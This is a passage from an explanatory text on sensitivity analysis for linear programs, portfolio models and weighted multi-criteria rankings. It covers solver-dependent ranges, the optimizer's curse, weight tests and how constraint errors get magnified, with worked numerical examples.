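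Dimény and Koltai (2020) explain in *Supporting Operations Management Decisions with LP Parametric Analyses Using AIMMS* that most commercial solvers report only the range of input values over which the current basis stays optimal. Managers usually care more about the range over which the optimal value keeps changing at the same rate, which doesn't depend on the solver's choice of basis. In their six-month production plan, the commercial solver CPLEX gave a range for the fourth month's hiring cost whose lower limit was too high.

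Two different plans can also be equally good, and the range of errors a solver reports can then depend on which one it finds. The manual for the modelling language GAMS gives an example in which two solvers, CPLEX and OSL, are used on the same transport problem and stop at different optimal bases. According to CPLEX's output, the cost of the route from Seattle to New York can fall by 0.009 but cannot rise at all if the basis is to stay optimal. According to OSL's, the cost can rise without limit but cannot fall. A planner deciding what to do if the cost rises would draw opposite conclusions from the two reports.

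Fellahi found similar disagreement over shadow prices, which measure the value of loosening a constraint (see the section on constraints). On a standard test problem with 27 constraints and 32 variables, the solvers HiGHS, Gurobi and CPLEX all found an optimal value of −464.7531. But for one constraint, HiGHS and Gurobi gave a shadow price of −2.2704 and CPLEX gave 0. Agreement on the optimal value is therefore not evidence that the rest of a solver's output is unique.

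A planner can avoid the dependence on a basis by asking how far a coefficient can move before the plan itself stops being optimal. *An Algorithm for the Separation-Preserving Transition of Clusterings* (2020) sets this up as another linear program. It uses duality, by which a plan is optimal exactly when some set of prices on the limits proves that no plan can do better. In the staff-hours program, let p be the price of a staff-hour and q the price of a budget unit. The resources each activity uses must be priced at no less than its benefit, so p + 2q ≥ c and p + q ≥ 1. The total price of the limits must equal the value of the plan, so 100p + 150q = 50c + 50. The only solution is p = 2 − c and q = c − 1. Neither price can be negative, so the plan is optimal only if c is between 1 and 2. Adding the vehicle limit can't narrow this range, because it only adds a price that can be zero.

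These ranges and prices don't apply to whole-number plans. Fellahi notes that HiGHS returns a shadow price of 0.0 for such a program, which a reader could mistake for a real price. The other solvers tested return nothing or raise an error. The dependable method is to change the coefficient and solve again. In Fellahi's example of assigning five tasks to three production lines, raising one cost from 9 to 12 raised the minimum total from 43 to 46.

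Solving again is often fast for linear programs too. In Fellahi's tests, rebuilding and solving a program with 500 constraints and 400 variables took about 64 milliseconds, so a thousand trial objectives would take about a minute.

### Changing several coefficients at once

Each range is computed as if every other number were exact. In the factory, a profit of 55 per chair and a profit of 25 per table are each within their ranges. But if both occur, the best plan becomes 50 chairs and no tables, which earns 2,750, while the old plan earns 2,700.

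Xu and Burer (2015), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis of the Optimal Value of Linear Programming*, describe a quick check called the 100-percent rule. It calculates each change as a share of its allowable change and adds up the shares. If the total is no more than 100 percent, the plan stays optimal. Here the change for the chair is 15 out of an allowable 20, or 75 percent, and the change for the table is 5 out of an allowable 10, or 50 percent. The total is 125 percent, so the rule gives no guarantee. The total can also exceed 100 percent when the plan is still optimal. If both profits fall by half, the total is 230 percent, but the plan doesn't change because it depends only on the ratio between the profits.

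The tolerance approach, which Richard Wendell introduced in the 1980s, finds the largest percentage by which all the coefficients can be wrong independently without changing the optimal plan. The worst case for the factory is a chair profit that is too low and a table profit that is too high. The plan stays optimal as long as 40(1 + t) is at most twice 30(1 − t), so the tolerance t is 20 percent. For the staff-hours program, the tolerance is only half a percent.

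Better knowledge of one coefficient can raise the tolerance for all the others. Wendell and Chen (2010), in *Tolerance Sensitivity Analysis*, give an example with four activities that bring in 12, 20, 18 and 40 per unit. If all four figures are uncertain, the tolerance is 8.47 percent. It rises to 12.93 percent if the planner is sure that the first figure is between 11.5 and 12.5, and to 17.24 percent if the planner knows it is exactly 12. A planner can use such comparisons to decide which coefficient to measure more carefully.

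In larger programs the tolerance is often close to zero, because some other corner is nearly as good as the best one. Wendell and Chen recommend looking instead at the largest possible loss for each size of error. The loss relative to a rival plan is largest when the true benefit is higher than specified for every activity the rival has more of, and lower than specified for every activity it has less of. For the staff-hours plan, the main rival is (0, 100), and if both benefits can be wrong by a share t, the loss is at most 100.5t − 0.5 once t exceeds half a percent. The loss is therefore at most about 0.5 for errors of 1 percent in both benefits and about 4.5 for errors of 5 percent, which is modest even though the tolerance is only half a percent.

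With many rivals, the calculation gets long because a large error can make almost any corner optimal. A planner can instead ask how much a plan could change without losing much benefit. *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* (2026) studies how individual variables differ among optimal and nearly optimal plans. The agency can require the total benefit to be at least 99 percent of the best, then find the smallest and largest x that meet this constraint, which are 0 and 51 hours. An official defending "50 hours" as the computed optimum should know that, in the model, a plan with x = 0 achieves at least 99 percent of the best total benefit.

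### The optimizer's curse

Even a planner who picks the right plan may expect too much from it. Suppose three options are all truly worth 0, and an analyst estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because the highest estimate usually has a positive error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it can be substantial.

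The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their simulation contained a mistake, and their correction (2007) gives larger figures.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Average disappointment | Figure first published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
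| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

When the gap between options is as large as the typical error, the chosen option still falls short of its estimate by more than half that error on average. The shortfall grows with the number of options, and an optimizer may search through millions. With ten equally good options, the highest estimate exceeds their true value by an average of 1.54 times the typical error, and with a hundred, by 2.51 times.

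An optimal plan can deliver less than predicted even when no other plan would have done better, so disappointment is not the same as loss. Suppose the first program's benefit is truly 1, and the agency is equally likely to estimate it as 0.9 or 1.1. At 0.9, the computed plan is (0, 100), with a predicted benefit of 100. At 1.1, it is (50, 50), with a predicted benefit of 105. The average prediction is 102.5, but both plans deliver exactly 100, the best possible, so the agency is disappointed by 2.5 on average but loses nothing. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this distinction in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, noting that the decisions may be fine even though the forecast of their value is too optimistic.

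Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate before comparing them, using Bayesian methods. The analyst first states what such options are usually worth, as an average m and a standard deviation s. If an estimate has an error with standard deviation r, and both follow normal curves, then

adjusted value = m + w × (estimate − m), where w = s²/(s² + r²).

If true values and errors both vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, w is a half. The highest of three estimates then averages 1.20, but the option with that estimate is worth only 0.60 on average. Halving the estimate corrects this overestimate on average.

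The adjustment leaves the order of the options unchanged when every estimate is equally reliable, but it can change the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. In the same example, an estimate of 2 with an error of 1 shrinks to 1, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error of 0.5 shrinks to 1.2, so the second option is now better.

The correction needs two more inputs from people, m and s, which can also be wrong. People can estimate them from past projects if somebody recorded what those projects were really worth. Without such a record, the spread of the current estimates gives a rough idea of s, since their variance should be about s² + r². If that variance is hardly larger than r², most of the apparent differences between the options are noise.

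### Evidence from investment portfolios

Investment is an unusually good test of these ideas because its inputs are hard to estimate and its outcomes are recorded. In the standard mean-variance model, an investor states the expected return of each asset and how the returns vary together. The computer then finds the portfolio that best balances high expected return against low variance.

Because the problem is smooth, the portfolio changes continuously with the expected returns, and *Sensitivity Analysis for Mean-Variance Portfolio Problems*, by Michael Best and Robert Grauer, shows that it moves along straight segments. But Best and Grauer (1991), in *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*, found that the proportion held in each asset can be extremely sensitive to the expected returns. They showed this mathematically for investors whose only constraint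 is their budget, and by computation for investors who also can't hold negative amounts.

Similar assets explain much of this. An investor who maximizes expected return minus 1.5 times the variance should split a portfolio equally between two funds with the same expected return and a volatility of 20 percent each. Suppose the investor overestimates one fund's return by one percentage point. If the funds' returns are uncorrelated, that fund's share rises to 54 percent. If their correlation is 0.9, it rises to 92 percent, because swapping one fund for the other hardly changes the risk. The loss is equivalent to 0.02 percentage points of return a year in the first case and 0.21 in the second. Both losses are small compared with the change in the portfolio, but many investors would not knowingly give up 0.21 points every year.

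Assuming errors of only one percentage point is also optimistic. With an annual volatility of 20 percent, the average return over 25 independent years has a standard error of 4 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take 400 years of data.

Chopra and Ziemba (1993), in *The Effect of Errors in Means, Variances, and Covariances on Optimal Portfolio Choice*, compared the losses caused by errors in different inputs. They took ten randomly selected stocks from the Dow Jones Industrial Average, estimated the inputs from monthly returns for 1980 to 1989, and treated those estimates as the truth. Then they changed the inputs, recomputed the portfolio and measured the loss as a share of its cash equivalent, the certain return that the investor would accept in its place. For an investor with a moderate tolerance for risk, errors in the expected returns caused about 11 times as much loss as errors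 in the variances, and about 21 times as much as errors in the covariances. These ratios should be smaller for an investor who cares more about risk and so puts more weight on the variance. An analyst can test almost any optimization this way, by changing one family of inputs at a time and recording the loss as well as the change in the plan.

Their experiment assumed that the true values were known, whereas *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) tested portfolios on returns that had not been used to fit the models. It compared fourteen optimization models, including several designed to reduce the effect of estimation error, with splitting the money equally among the assets. Across seven sets of real data, no model consistently beat the equal split on return relative to risk, certainty-equivalent return or amount of trading. Estimation error more than offset the gain from optimizing.

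The equal split does well because it uses no estimates. It doesn't suit every problem, since a factory that made equal numbers of every product might run out of material. But most planning problems have some equally simple rule, such as repeating last year's plan. If the computed plan can't beat that rule on data that weren't used to compute it, the estimates are probably too poor to justify optimizing with them.

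## Testing a ranking against errors in its weights

Like a linear program, a weighted ranking has a weighted sum as its objective, but the computer chooses from a fixed list, with no constraints to satisfy or basis to find. An analyst can therefore work out by hand how large an error in a weight would put a different option first.

### The smallest change that reverses two options

Suppose one option scores 8 on the first criterion and 5 on the second, while a rival scores 5 and 8.1. If the first weight is w and the second is 1 − w, the totals are 5 + 3w and 8.1 − 3.1w. The first option ranks higher when w is above about 0.508, and the rival ranks higher when w is below it. With equal weights, the rival wins by 6.55 to 6.50. Someone whose true weight is 0.51 but who states 0.50 gets the wrong option, although the loss is only 0.011. If the true weight is 0.60 and the stated weight is still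 0.50, the loss is 0.56.

The same reasoning works for any number of criteria. Let G be the leader's advantage over a rival in total score, and let d be the leader's score on one criterion minus the rival's. Adding δ to that criterion's weight changes the advantage to G + δd, which reaches zero when δ = −G/d. As a share of the original weight w, the change is −G/(wd). The other weights don't need adjusting, because rescaling all the weights to sum to 1 doesn't affect the order. If the formula would make the weight negative, no change in that weight alone can reverse the pair's order. *A sensitivity analysis approach for some deterministic multi-criteria decision-making methods* (Triantaphyllou and Sanchez, 1997) develops a test of this kind for both weights and scores.

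The formula divides by the weight times the difference in scores, so a criterion with a small weight can be the critical one if the options differ greatly on it. For example, the tenant who gave 100 points to rent, 60 to the commute and 20 to the shops might be choosing among three flats, scored from 0 to 1 on each criterion.

| Flat | Rent | Commute | Shops | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
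| Market | €870 (0.70) | 10 km (0.50) | 180 m (0.80) | 70 + 30 + 16 = 116 |
| Park | €816 (0.76) | 9 km (0.60) | 460 m (0.10) | 76 + 36 + 2 = 114 |
| Station | €1,140 (0.40) | 5 km (1.00) | 300 m (0.50) | 40 + 60 + 10 = 110 |

Market comes first. The next table gives the smallest change in each weight that would displace it.

| Criterion | Points given | Points at which Market loses first place | Change | New leader |
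|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 100 | below 80 | −20% | Station |
| Commute | 60 | above 72 | +20% | Station |
| Shops | 20 | below 17.1 | −14% | Park |

The shops have the smallest weight, but that weight needs the smallest percentage change to alter the ranking. The tenant could have rounded 15 points up to 20, and that alone could decide between Market and Park. The mistake would cost little. The 100 points for rent cover a range of 900 euros, so each point is worth 9 euros a month. With 15 points for the shops, Park leads by only 1.5 points, or 13.50 euros a month. An error in a score can matter just as much, since Market would lose its 2-point lead if it were 220 metres from the shops instead of 180.

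In a long ranking, a tiny change in one weight is often enough to swap two options, which can sound more alarming than it is. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (Abdussami, Daley and colleagues, 2026) ranked 85 retired American coal plants as sites for fusion power stations, using 21 criteria and the judgements of five experts. Landslide hazard had only about 4 percent of the total weight, but by the paper's calculation, changing that weight by 0.07 percent of its value was enough to swap two sites. Federal incentives, with about 17 percent of the total weight, needed a change of 2.5 percent. The test compared all 3,570 pairs of sites and counted any swap. The scores ran from 0.319 to 0.637, so neighbouring sites were less than 0.004 apart on average, and a swap between the 40th and 41st sites would not affect the choice of a single location. A developer would learn more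 from the smallest change that displaces the top site or removes a site from the shortlist.

Another common test changes each weight by a fixed amount and measures how far the whole order moves. Yousefimehr, Ghatee and colleagues (2026), in *Data Balancing Strategies*, did this for a ranking of research papers scored on five criteria, each with a starting weight of 0.20. They changed one weight at a time to 0.10 or 0.30 and rescaled the rest. They then compared the old and new orders by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The values of τ ranged from 0.967 down to 0.733, at which roughly one pair in eight had swapped. Some papers moved by as much as 5.5 places.

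The lowest value came from halving the weight on how closely a method is built into a learning system. Raising the same weight by half gave 0.943, so a test in only one direction could have missed the problem. Kendall's τ also counts a swap at the bottom of the list the same as one at the top, so it is a poor guide for someone who will read only the first few papers.

### Varying all the weights together

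The tenant may have misjudged several weights at once. An analyst can allow for this by drawing many sets of weights from the plausible intervals, recomputing the ranking for each set and finding the share of sets in which each option comes first. Operations researchers call this method *stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis*, or SMAA, and call the share an option's acceptability. They usually report the shares for second and later places too.

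For the tenant, the widened intervals were 0.42 to 0.82 for rent, 0.08 to 0.46 for the commute and 0.07 to 0.15 for the shops. A simple way to keep the total at 1 is to draw the commute and shops weights at random from their intervals, give the remainder to rent, and discard the set if rent falls outside its interval. Drawing all three weights separately and dividing each by their total also makes them add up to 1, but it can put a weight outside its interval. For example, draws of 0.82, 0.08 and 0.07 would give rent a weight of 0.845, which is above its upper limit of 0.82.

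With enough draws, the results settle at these values:

| Flat | Comes first | Largest possible loss from choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 59% | €146 a month |
| Park | 21% | €173 a month |
| Station | 20% | €276 a month |

Ten thousand draws are enough here, since the standard error of the 59 percent is half a percentage point. The last column shows the most that each flat can fall below the best one under any allowed weights, expressed as rent. Market does best on both measures, but by choosing it the tenant could still be giving up a flat worth 146 euros a month more, which is a good reason to ask another question before signing a lease.

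The analyst can also use SMAA to decide what to ask the tenant, by averaging the weights that put each option first and showing the tenant the result. For Station, the averages are 0.47 for rent, 0.42 for the commute and 0.11 for the shops. A tenant who would pay 800 euros a month to cut the commute from 15 kilometres to 5 has weights close to these, and should take Station.

Reading the 59 percent as the probability that Market is the right choice assumes that the tenant's true weights are equally likely to lie anywhere in the allowed region, which nobody knows to be true. If weights near the middle are more likely than weights near the edges, the shares will change, so the calculation is worth repeating with another distribution.

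In *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, Hamel and Kostner (2024) set a lower and an upper limit for each weight instead of using probabilities. They then count how many options a given option equals or beats under its least favourable weights. In one of their examples, students' average marks get between 70 and 80 percent of the weight, and credits earned get the rest. This method can't separate the three flats, because each comes last under some weights in the tenant's intervals. A worst-case rank is more useful when the list is long or the intervals are narrow.

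### Finding which weight is responsible

If joint sampling shows that the choice is uncertain, the analyst will want to know which weight to measure better. A *Sobol index*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is the share of an output's variance that comes from one input. For an output Y and an input X,

first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y).

To estimate the *first-order index* of an input X, the analyst fixes X at one value, averages the output Y over all the other inputs, and repeats this for many values of X. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of Y, and it measures the effect of X alone. The *total index* also includes effects that X has only in combination with other inputs. It is the average variance of Y that remains when every input except X is fixed, divided by the total variance of Y.

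The standard method assumes that the inputs vary independently, but weights that sum to 1 cannot. Since only the ratios between the weights matter, the analyst can fix rent at 100 points and vary the other two freely. Suppose the commute can have from 30 to 90 points and the shops from 10 to 30, which is 50% below to 50% above the tenant's figures. The variance then divides as follows, with rounding.

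| Output | Commute alone | Shops alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market's lead over Park | 16% | 84% | 0% |
| Market's lead over Station | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Whether Market comes first (1 or 0) | 37% | 35% | 27% |

Which weight matters more depends on the question. A tenant deciding between Market and Park should think harder about the shops, and one deciding between Market and Station should think harder about the commute. Each lead is a weighted sum, so changing one weight has the same effect on it whatever the other weight is. But one weight's effect on which option comes first can depend on the other. Market never wins if the shops have fewer than about 13 points, whatever the commute's weight, but if they have 30, the commute's weight decides whether Market wins. Changing one weight at a time from the tenant's original answer would miss such combinations.

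Variance can be a poor summary when the decision is a choice between separate options. Suppose Market led Station by 50 points instead of 6 at the original weights, with the same differences in commute and shops. The variance of the lead and both of its indices would be the same, but no weights in these ranges could change the choice. Indices for an option's own total are even less useful, since a weight that raises every flat's total equally doesn't change the order.

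Using "comes first" as the output avoids both problems, but it treats a defeat by 1 euro the same as a defeat by 146 and ignores which option wins instead. If Market came first in 99 percent of the draws, the indices would still divide the tiny variance into shares that add up to 100 percent, and one weight might look very important. An analyst should report the indices only alongside the share of draws in which each option comes first and the possible losses.

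### Evidence that weights often matter little

In the 1970s, several psychologists concluded that people could skip most of this work. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared ways of predicting outcomes from a few measurements. In one study, judges predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by other students. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the grades. Random weights, with only their signs chosen sensibly, gave an average correlation of 0.51, and equal weights gave 0.60. Weights fitted by regression gave 0.57 on cases not used in the fitting.

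Regression beat equal weights, by 0.46 to 0.34, at telling neurosis from psychosis in 861 psychiatric patients, but equal weights again beat the judges' average of 0.28. An even simpler formula subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex. In Dawes's article, the result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples, an example Harford (2026) retells in *The surprising power of simple predictions*.

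Dawes took the explanation, a *flat maximum*, from Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards. Near the best weights, the quality of the result changes very slowly as the weights change, like the height of the ground near the top of a rounded hill. Weights that are roughly right therefore do almost as well as the best ones.

How far this extends to equal weights depends on whether the criteria agree with each other. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives a formula for two criteria with equal variance. If the correlation between them is ρ and the true weights are w and 1 − w, the correlation between the true totals and the equally weighted totals is

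√((1 + ρ)/2) / √(1 − 2(1 − ρ)w(1 − w)).

The table applies it to true weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

| Correlation between the criteria | Correlation between true and equally weighted totals |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 |
| −0.93 | 0.36 |

Students with high test scores also tend to have high grades, so almost any positive weights on the two will rank the students in a similar order. When the criteria conflict, changing the weights favours one group of options at the expense of another.

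Most real choices involve conflicting criteria, even when the full list of options doesn't look that way. An option is *dominated* if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. No sensible person would choose it, whatever the weights. Once dominated options are removed, an option that beats another on one criterion must be worse on a different one, which tends to make the correlations between criteria negative.

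Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, illustrate this with eight imaginary cars scored at random on four criteria. The correlations between the criteria are all positive across the eight cars, but when they remove the four dominated cars, one correlation falls from 0.06 to −0.89. With true weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the best car is worth 78.7. Choosing with equal weights gives a car worth 65.1, a loss of 17 percent.

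They also report an unpublished simulation that David Seaver ran in 1973 with 1,000 options and five criteria. The true weights were in the ratio 81 : 49 : 25 : 9 : 1. Totals computed with equal weights had a correlation of 0.75 with the true totals across all the options, but only 0.51 among the 100 options that no other option dominated. Weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which are wrong but in the right order, gave correlations of 0.97 across all the options and 0.96 among those 100.

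A correlation over the whole list doesn't measure the loss from choosing one option, so McClelland also calculated that loss for options spread along a quarter-circle, where getting more of one good thing means accepting less of another. If the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, choosing by equal weights loses about 10 percent of the best possible value, and choosing by the reversed weights loses 40 percent. Any first weight between 0.6 and 0.9 loses less than 5 percent. On this curve, the share of the best possible value kept is the cosine of the angle between the true and stated weights, with each set drawn as an arrow. A cosine stays near 1 for small angles and then falls quickly, so the maximum is flat, but equal weights may be too far from it to keep the loss small.

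Dawes and McClelland drew different lessons from the same decision. The Denver police needed new handgun ammunition, and policymakers couldn't agree on how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the injuries it would cause. Researchers recommended equal weights, and the city accepted the bullet that ranked highest. Dawes presents this as a success, noting that the new bullet was better on both counts than the one then in use.

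McClelland points out that only three of the 80 bullets can rank first, whatever the weights, and each does so over a different range of weights. If the correct weight for stopping power were 0.7, the bullet chosen with equal weights would score 0.45 and the best bullet 0.70, a loss of 35 percent. Equal weights may have been a fair compromise between the two sides, but they were not a safe estimate of what either side wanted.

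McClelland suggests that ranking the criteria by importance may be accurate enough for most decisions. But with weights of 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11, Station replaces Market as the top choice, even though the tenant's order of rent, commute and shops is unchanged. The right order usually limits the loss from choosing the wrong flat, but a tenant who cares about 50 or 100 euros a month still needs the intervals.

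### Reversals caused by adding or removing an option

Adding an option can also change a ranking, even when the weights stay the same. Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, reproduce an example by Belton and Gear with three equally weighted criteria. The first option scores 1, 9 and 8, the second 9, 1 and 9, and the third 1, 1 and 1. The original version of AHP divides each score by the total for its criterion, then averages the results for each option. This gives the options overall scores of 0.45, 0.47 and 0.08, so the second ranks highest. Adding an exact copy of the second option as a fourth changes the overall scores to 0.37, 0.29, 0.06 and 0.29, so the first option now ranks highest.

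Because the second option is strong on the first and third criteria, the copy raised the totals for those criteria by more than the total for the second criterion. Dividing by the new totals therefore reduced the second option's advantages more than its disadvantage. Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the highest score instead, which prevents the reversal in this example. Thomas Saaty, who devised AHP, objected that nobody should enter identical options. But Triantaphyllou and Mann had already shown that options that aren't identical can cause similar reversals in both versions.

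The tenant could run into the same trouble with ordinary 0-to-1 scores. Suppose an agent adds a flat that costs 2,400 euros and has no chance of winning. If the analyst stretches the rent scale to run from 600 to 2,400 euros but keeps rent's weight at 100 points, each euro of rent counts for half as much as before. Market now has 131 points, Park 126 and Station 140, which moves Station from last place to first. Doubling rent's points to 200 would restore the old order, but as the experiments on ranges showed, people adjust their weights too little. It is safer to set the scale before collecting the options and keep it fixed. The difference between two flats' totals then depends only on their own scores and the weights, so adding a third flat can't reverse their order.

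Many scoring methods are more complicated than a weighted sum and compare each option with the best and worst on the list. Nabavi, Wang and Rangaiah (2024), in *Sensitivity Assessment of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods in Chemical Engineering Optimization Applications*, tested eight methods by removing some options and, separately, by rewriting a criterion as its reciprocal. A forklift's lifting speed, for instance, can be given in metres per minute, where more is better, or in minutes per metre, where less is better. Both contain the same information, but rewriting criteria this way changed the rankings more than removing options did. In most of these tests, a formula computed the weights from the spread of the scores, so removing an option could also change the weights.

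Hamel and Kostner argue that some reversals are informative. Their method counts how many other options each option beats, so adding five options that are worse than a given option in every respect can raise its count from 1 to 6. A high count may therefore mean only that the list contains many inferior versions of that option.

An analyst can find the cause of a reversal by changing one part of the calculation at a time. The analyst keeps the weights fixed, deletes each option in turn, and recomputes the ranking. If the remaining options change order, the scoring method is the cause, and better weights won't fix it. The weight tests are worth running once the order stays the same after every deletion.

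## Testing a plan against errors in its constraints

An error in a constraint can make a plan impossible to carry out, whereas an error in a benefit makes the plan worth less than it could have been. Optimal plans are especially vulnerable to constraint errors because they usually use everything the constraints allow. The staff-hours plan of (50, 50) uses all 100 staff-hours and all 150 budget units, since anything left over could have produced more benefit. If an hour in the first program really costs 2.02 budget units instead of 2, the plan needs 151 units and exceeds the budget.

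Suppose a plan exactly meets several limits, and each limit has an independent error that is equally likely to loosen or tighten it. The chance that the plan satisfies every limit is one in four with two limits and about one in a thousand with ten. More precise measurement makes the violations smaller, but not less likely as long as some error remains in each limit.

Western Australia's electricity market had a problem of this kind. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) uses an optimization program called the dispatch engine to calculate how much each power station should produce. Some facilities were operating near the edge of the range in which they could provide backup services, and minor errors in their measured output could put them outside it. According to AEMO's *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm*, the engine could then drop them from those services, and potentially from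 supplying energy. In October 2023, AEMO added a tolerance to the calculation.

### How cancellation magnifies an error

A 1 percent error in one cost makes the staff-hours plan exceed its budget by only 0.67 percent. The violation can be much larger when a constraint limits the difference between two big quantities. Suppose a depot receives x₁ tonnes, ships x₂ tonnes and must keep at least 1 tonne, so that x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1. The plan x₁ = 1,000 and x₂ = 999 satisfies this exactly. But if 0.1 percent of each delivery is lost and each shipment is 0.1 percent too heavy, the left side becomes 999 − 999.999, or −0.999. The depot runs out with almost a tonne still to ship, so errors of 0.1 percent have caused a shortfall of about 200 percent of the required minimum.

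For a constraint with terms aⱼxⱼ and a limit b, a relative error of up to ε in each uncertain coefficient can use up, at worst, this share of the limit:

ε × (sum of |aⱼxⱼ| over the uncertain terms) / |b|.

The part after ε is a magnification factor. It is 1,999 for the depot and (100 + 50)/150, or 1, for the agency's budget. If every term is positive and the plan is exactly on the limit, the factor can't exceed 1. Ordinary budgets and capacities therefore don't magnify errors, but stock balances and other constraints that involve differences can.

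Errors with a common cause may cancel out. If the same scale weighs the depot's deliveries and shipments and is off by 0.1 percent, the left side of the constraint is also off by only 0.1 percent, at 0.999 or 1.001 instead of 1.

The best-known example of magnification is PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from NETLIB, a public collection of linear programs for testing solvers. In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski print one of its constraints and the plan that the solver CPLEX returned. Under that plan, one term in the constraint contributes 104,958 and seven others subtract 104,935, which leaves 23.4, exactly the required minimum. The large term has a coefficient of 1, which they treat as exact because it probably reflects the structure of the problem. The others have coefficients such as −8.598819, which look like measurements or forecasts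 and are unlikely to be accurate to more than three or four digits.

If all seven uncertain coefficients are wrong by 0.1 percent in the harmful direction, the left side of the constraint falls by 104.9, about 450 percent of the limit. An earlier survey, *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002), gives the same 450 percent for errors of 0.01 percent, but the printed coefficients produce that figure only with errors of 0.1 percent.

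Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew 1,000 sets of independent random errors of up to 0.1 percent, because it might seem unlikely that all seven errors would be harmful at once. Half of the sets broke the constraint, and 18 percent broke it by more than 150 percent of the limit. They report a mean violation of 125 percent. Recalculating from the coefficients shows that this is the mean for the sets that broke the constraint, and that it falls to about 63 percent if the others count as zero. The errors may also not be independent. The seven uncertain terms all have the same sign, so a shared error, such as a wrong conversion factor, would produce the worst case instead of canceling as it does at the depot.

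Carrying out a plan imprecisely has the same effect as a wrong coefficient, because doing 0.1 percent too much of an activity raises its term in the constraint by 0.1 percent. CPLEX's plan sets one PILOT4 variable to 174,397.0389573037, and nobody could run a real process that precisely. This kind of error affects even terms whose coefficient is exactly 1. If every quantity in the plan could be off by 0.1 percent, the worst violation would double to about 900 percent.

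The 2002 survey also has an engineering example, in which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski calculated how strongly to drive each of 40 rings in an antenna. The response had to be between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions and as small as possible in the others. The computed design kept the unwanted response below about 0.018. They then simulated 100 antennas with random errors of up to 0.1 percent in the settings. The largest unwanted response was at least 97 in all 100, and 536 in the worst. For such small errors to have this effect, the contributions of the separate rings must have added up to about 97,000 or more before they cancelled.

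### Violations across 90 test problems

PILOT4 could have been an unusual case, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) ran a similar test on 90 NETLIB problems in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*. They treated a coefficient as exact if it was in an equality constraint, or if it was in an inequality and was a simple fraction with a denominator of at most 100. They gave the other coefficients random errors of 0.01 percent and checked whether each original plan was still feasible.

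In 13 of the 90 problems, the plan broke at least one constraint by more than 50 percent of its limit. In 6 of those, the violation was more than 100 percent, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000 percent. That violation must be in a different PILOT4 constraint from the one with the limit of 23.4, which can't be violated by more than 45 percent when the errors are 0.01 percent. A violation of 210,000 percent requires a magnification factor of at least 21 million, so the constraint's limit must be tiny compared with its terms.

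Expressing a violation as a percentage of a tiny limit can exaggerate the harm. A shortfall of 105 units is 450 percent of a limit of 23.4, but only 0.1 percent of the 105,000 units on either side of the constraint. The shortfall might not matter if the missing units could be bought, but it would if the constraint keeps a tank from overflowing. An analyst should therefore record each violation in its own units as well as in percent.

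The figure of 13 in 90 also can't be used to estimate how often everyday plans fail, because NETLIB is a collection for testing solvers, not a random sample of the programs that organizations run. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also had to guess from a number's appearance whether it was uncertain, and such guesses can be wrong, since 0.25 may be a rough guess and −0.946049 an exact unit conversion. The other 77 problems had no violation above 50 percent. The study is still a good reason to test, because a solver's ordinary output doesn't show which problems are among the 13, and because protecting the plans against errors of 0.1 percent worsened the objective by less than 1 percent in every problem.

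### What a limit is worth

The *shadow price* of a constraint is the change in the optimal value per unit change in its limit. With 101 staff-hours instead of 100, the agency's best plan is (49, 52), worth 101.49, so the shadow price of a staff-hour is 0.99. With 151 budget units instead of 150, the best plan is (51, 49), worth 100.51, so the shadow price of a budget unit is 0.01. A limit that the plan doesn't reach has a shadow price of zero.

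These prices hold only while the same constraints determine the best corner. The table changes one limit at a time and keeps the other at its original value.

| Limit | Where it lies | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-hours | below 75 | 1.01 |
| | 75 to 150 | 0.99 |
| | above 150 | 0 |
| Budget units | below 100 | 1 |
| | 100 to 200 | 0.01 |
| | above 200 | 0 |

Cutting the budget from 150 to 90 causes a loss of 10.50, because below 100 units the agency can no longer afford to use all its staff. A manager who relied on the shadow price of 0.01 could expect a loss of only 0.60. Solvers usually print the range in which each shadow price is valid.

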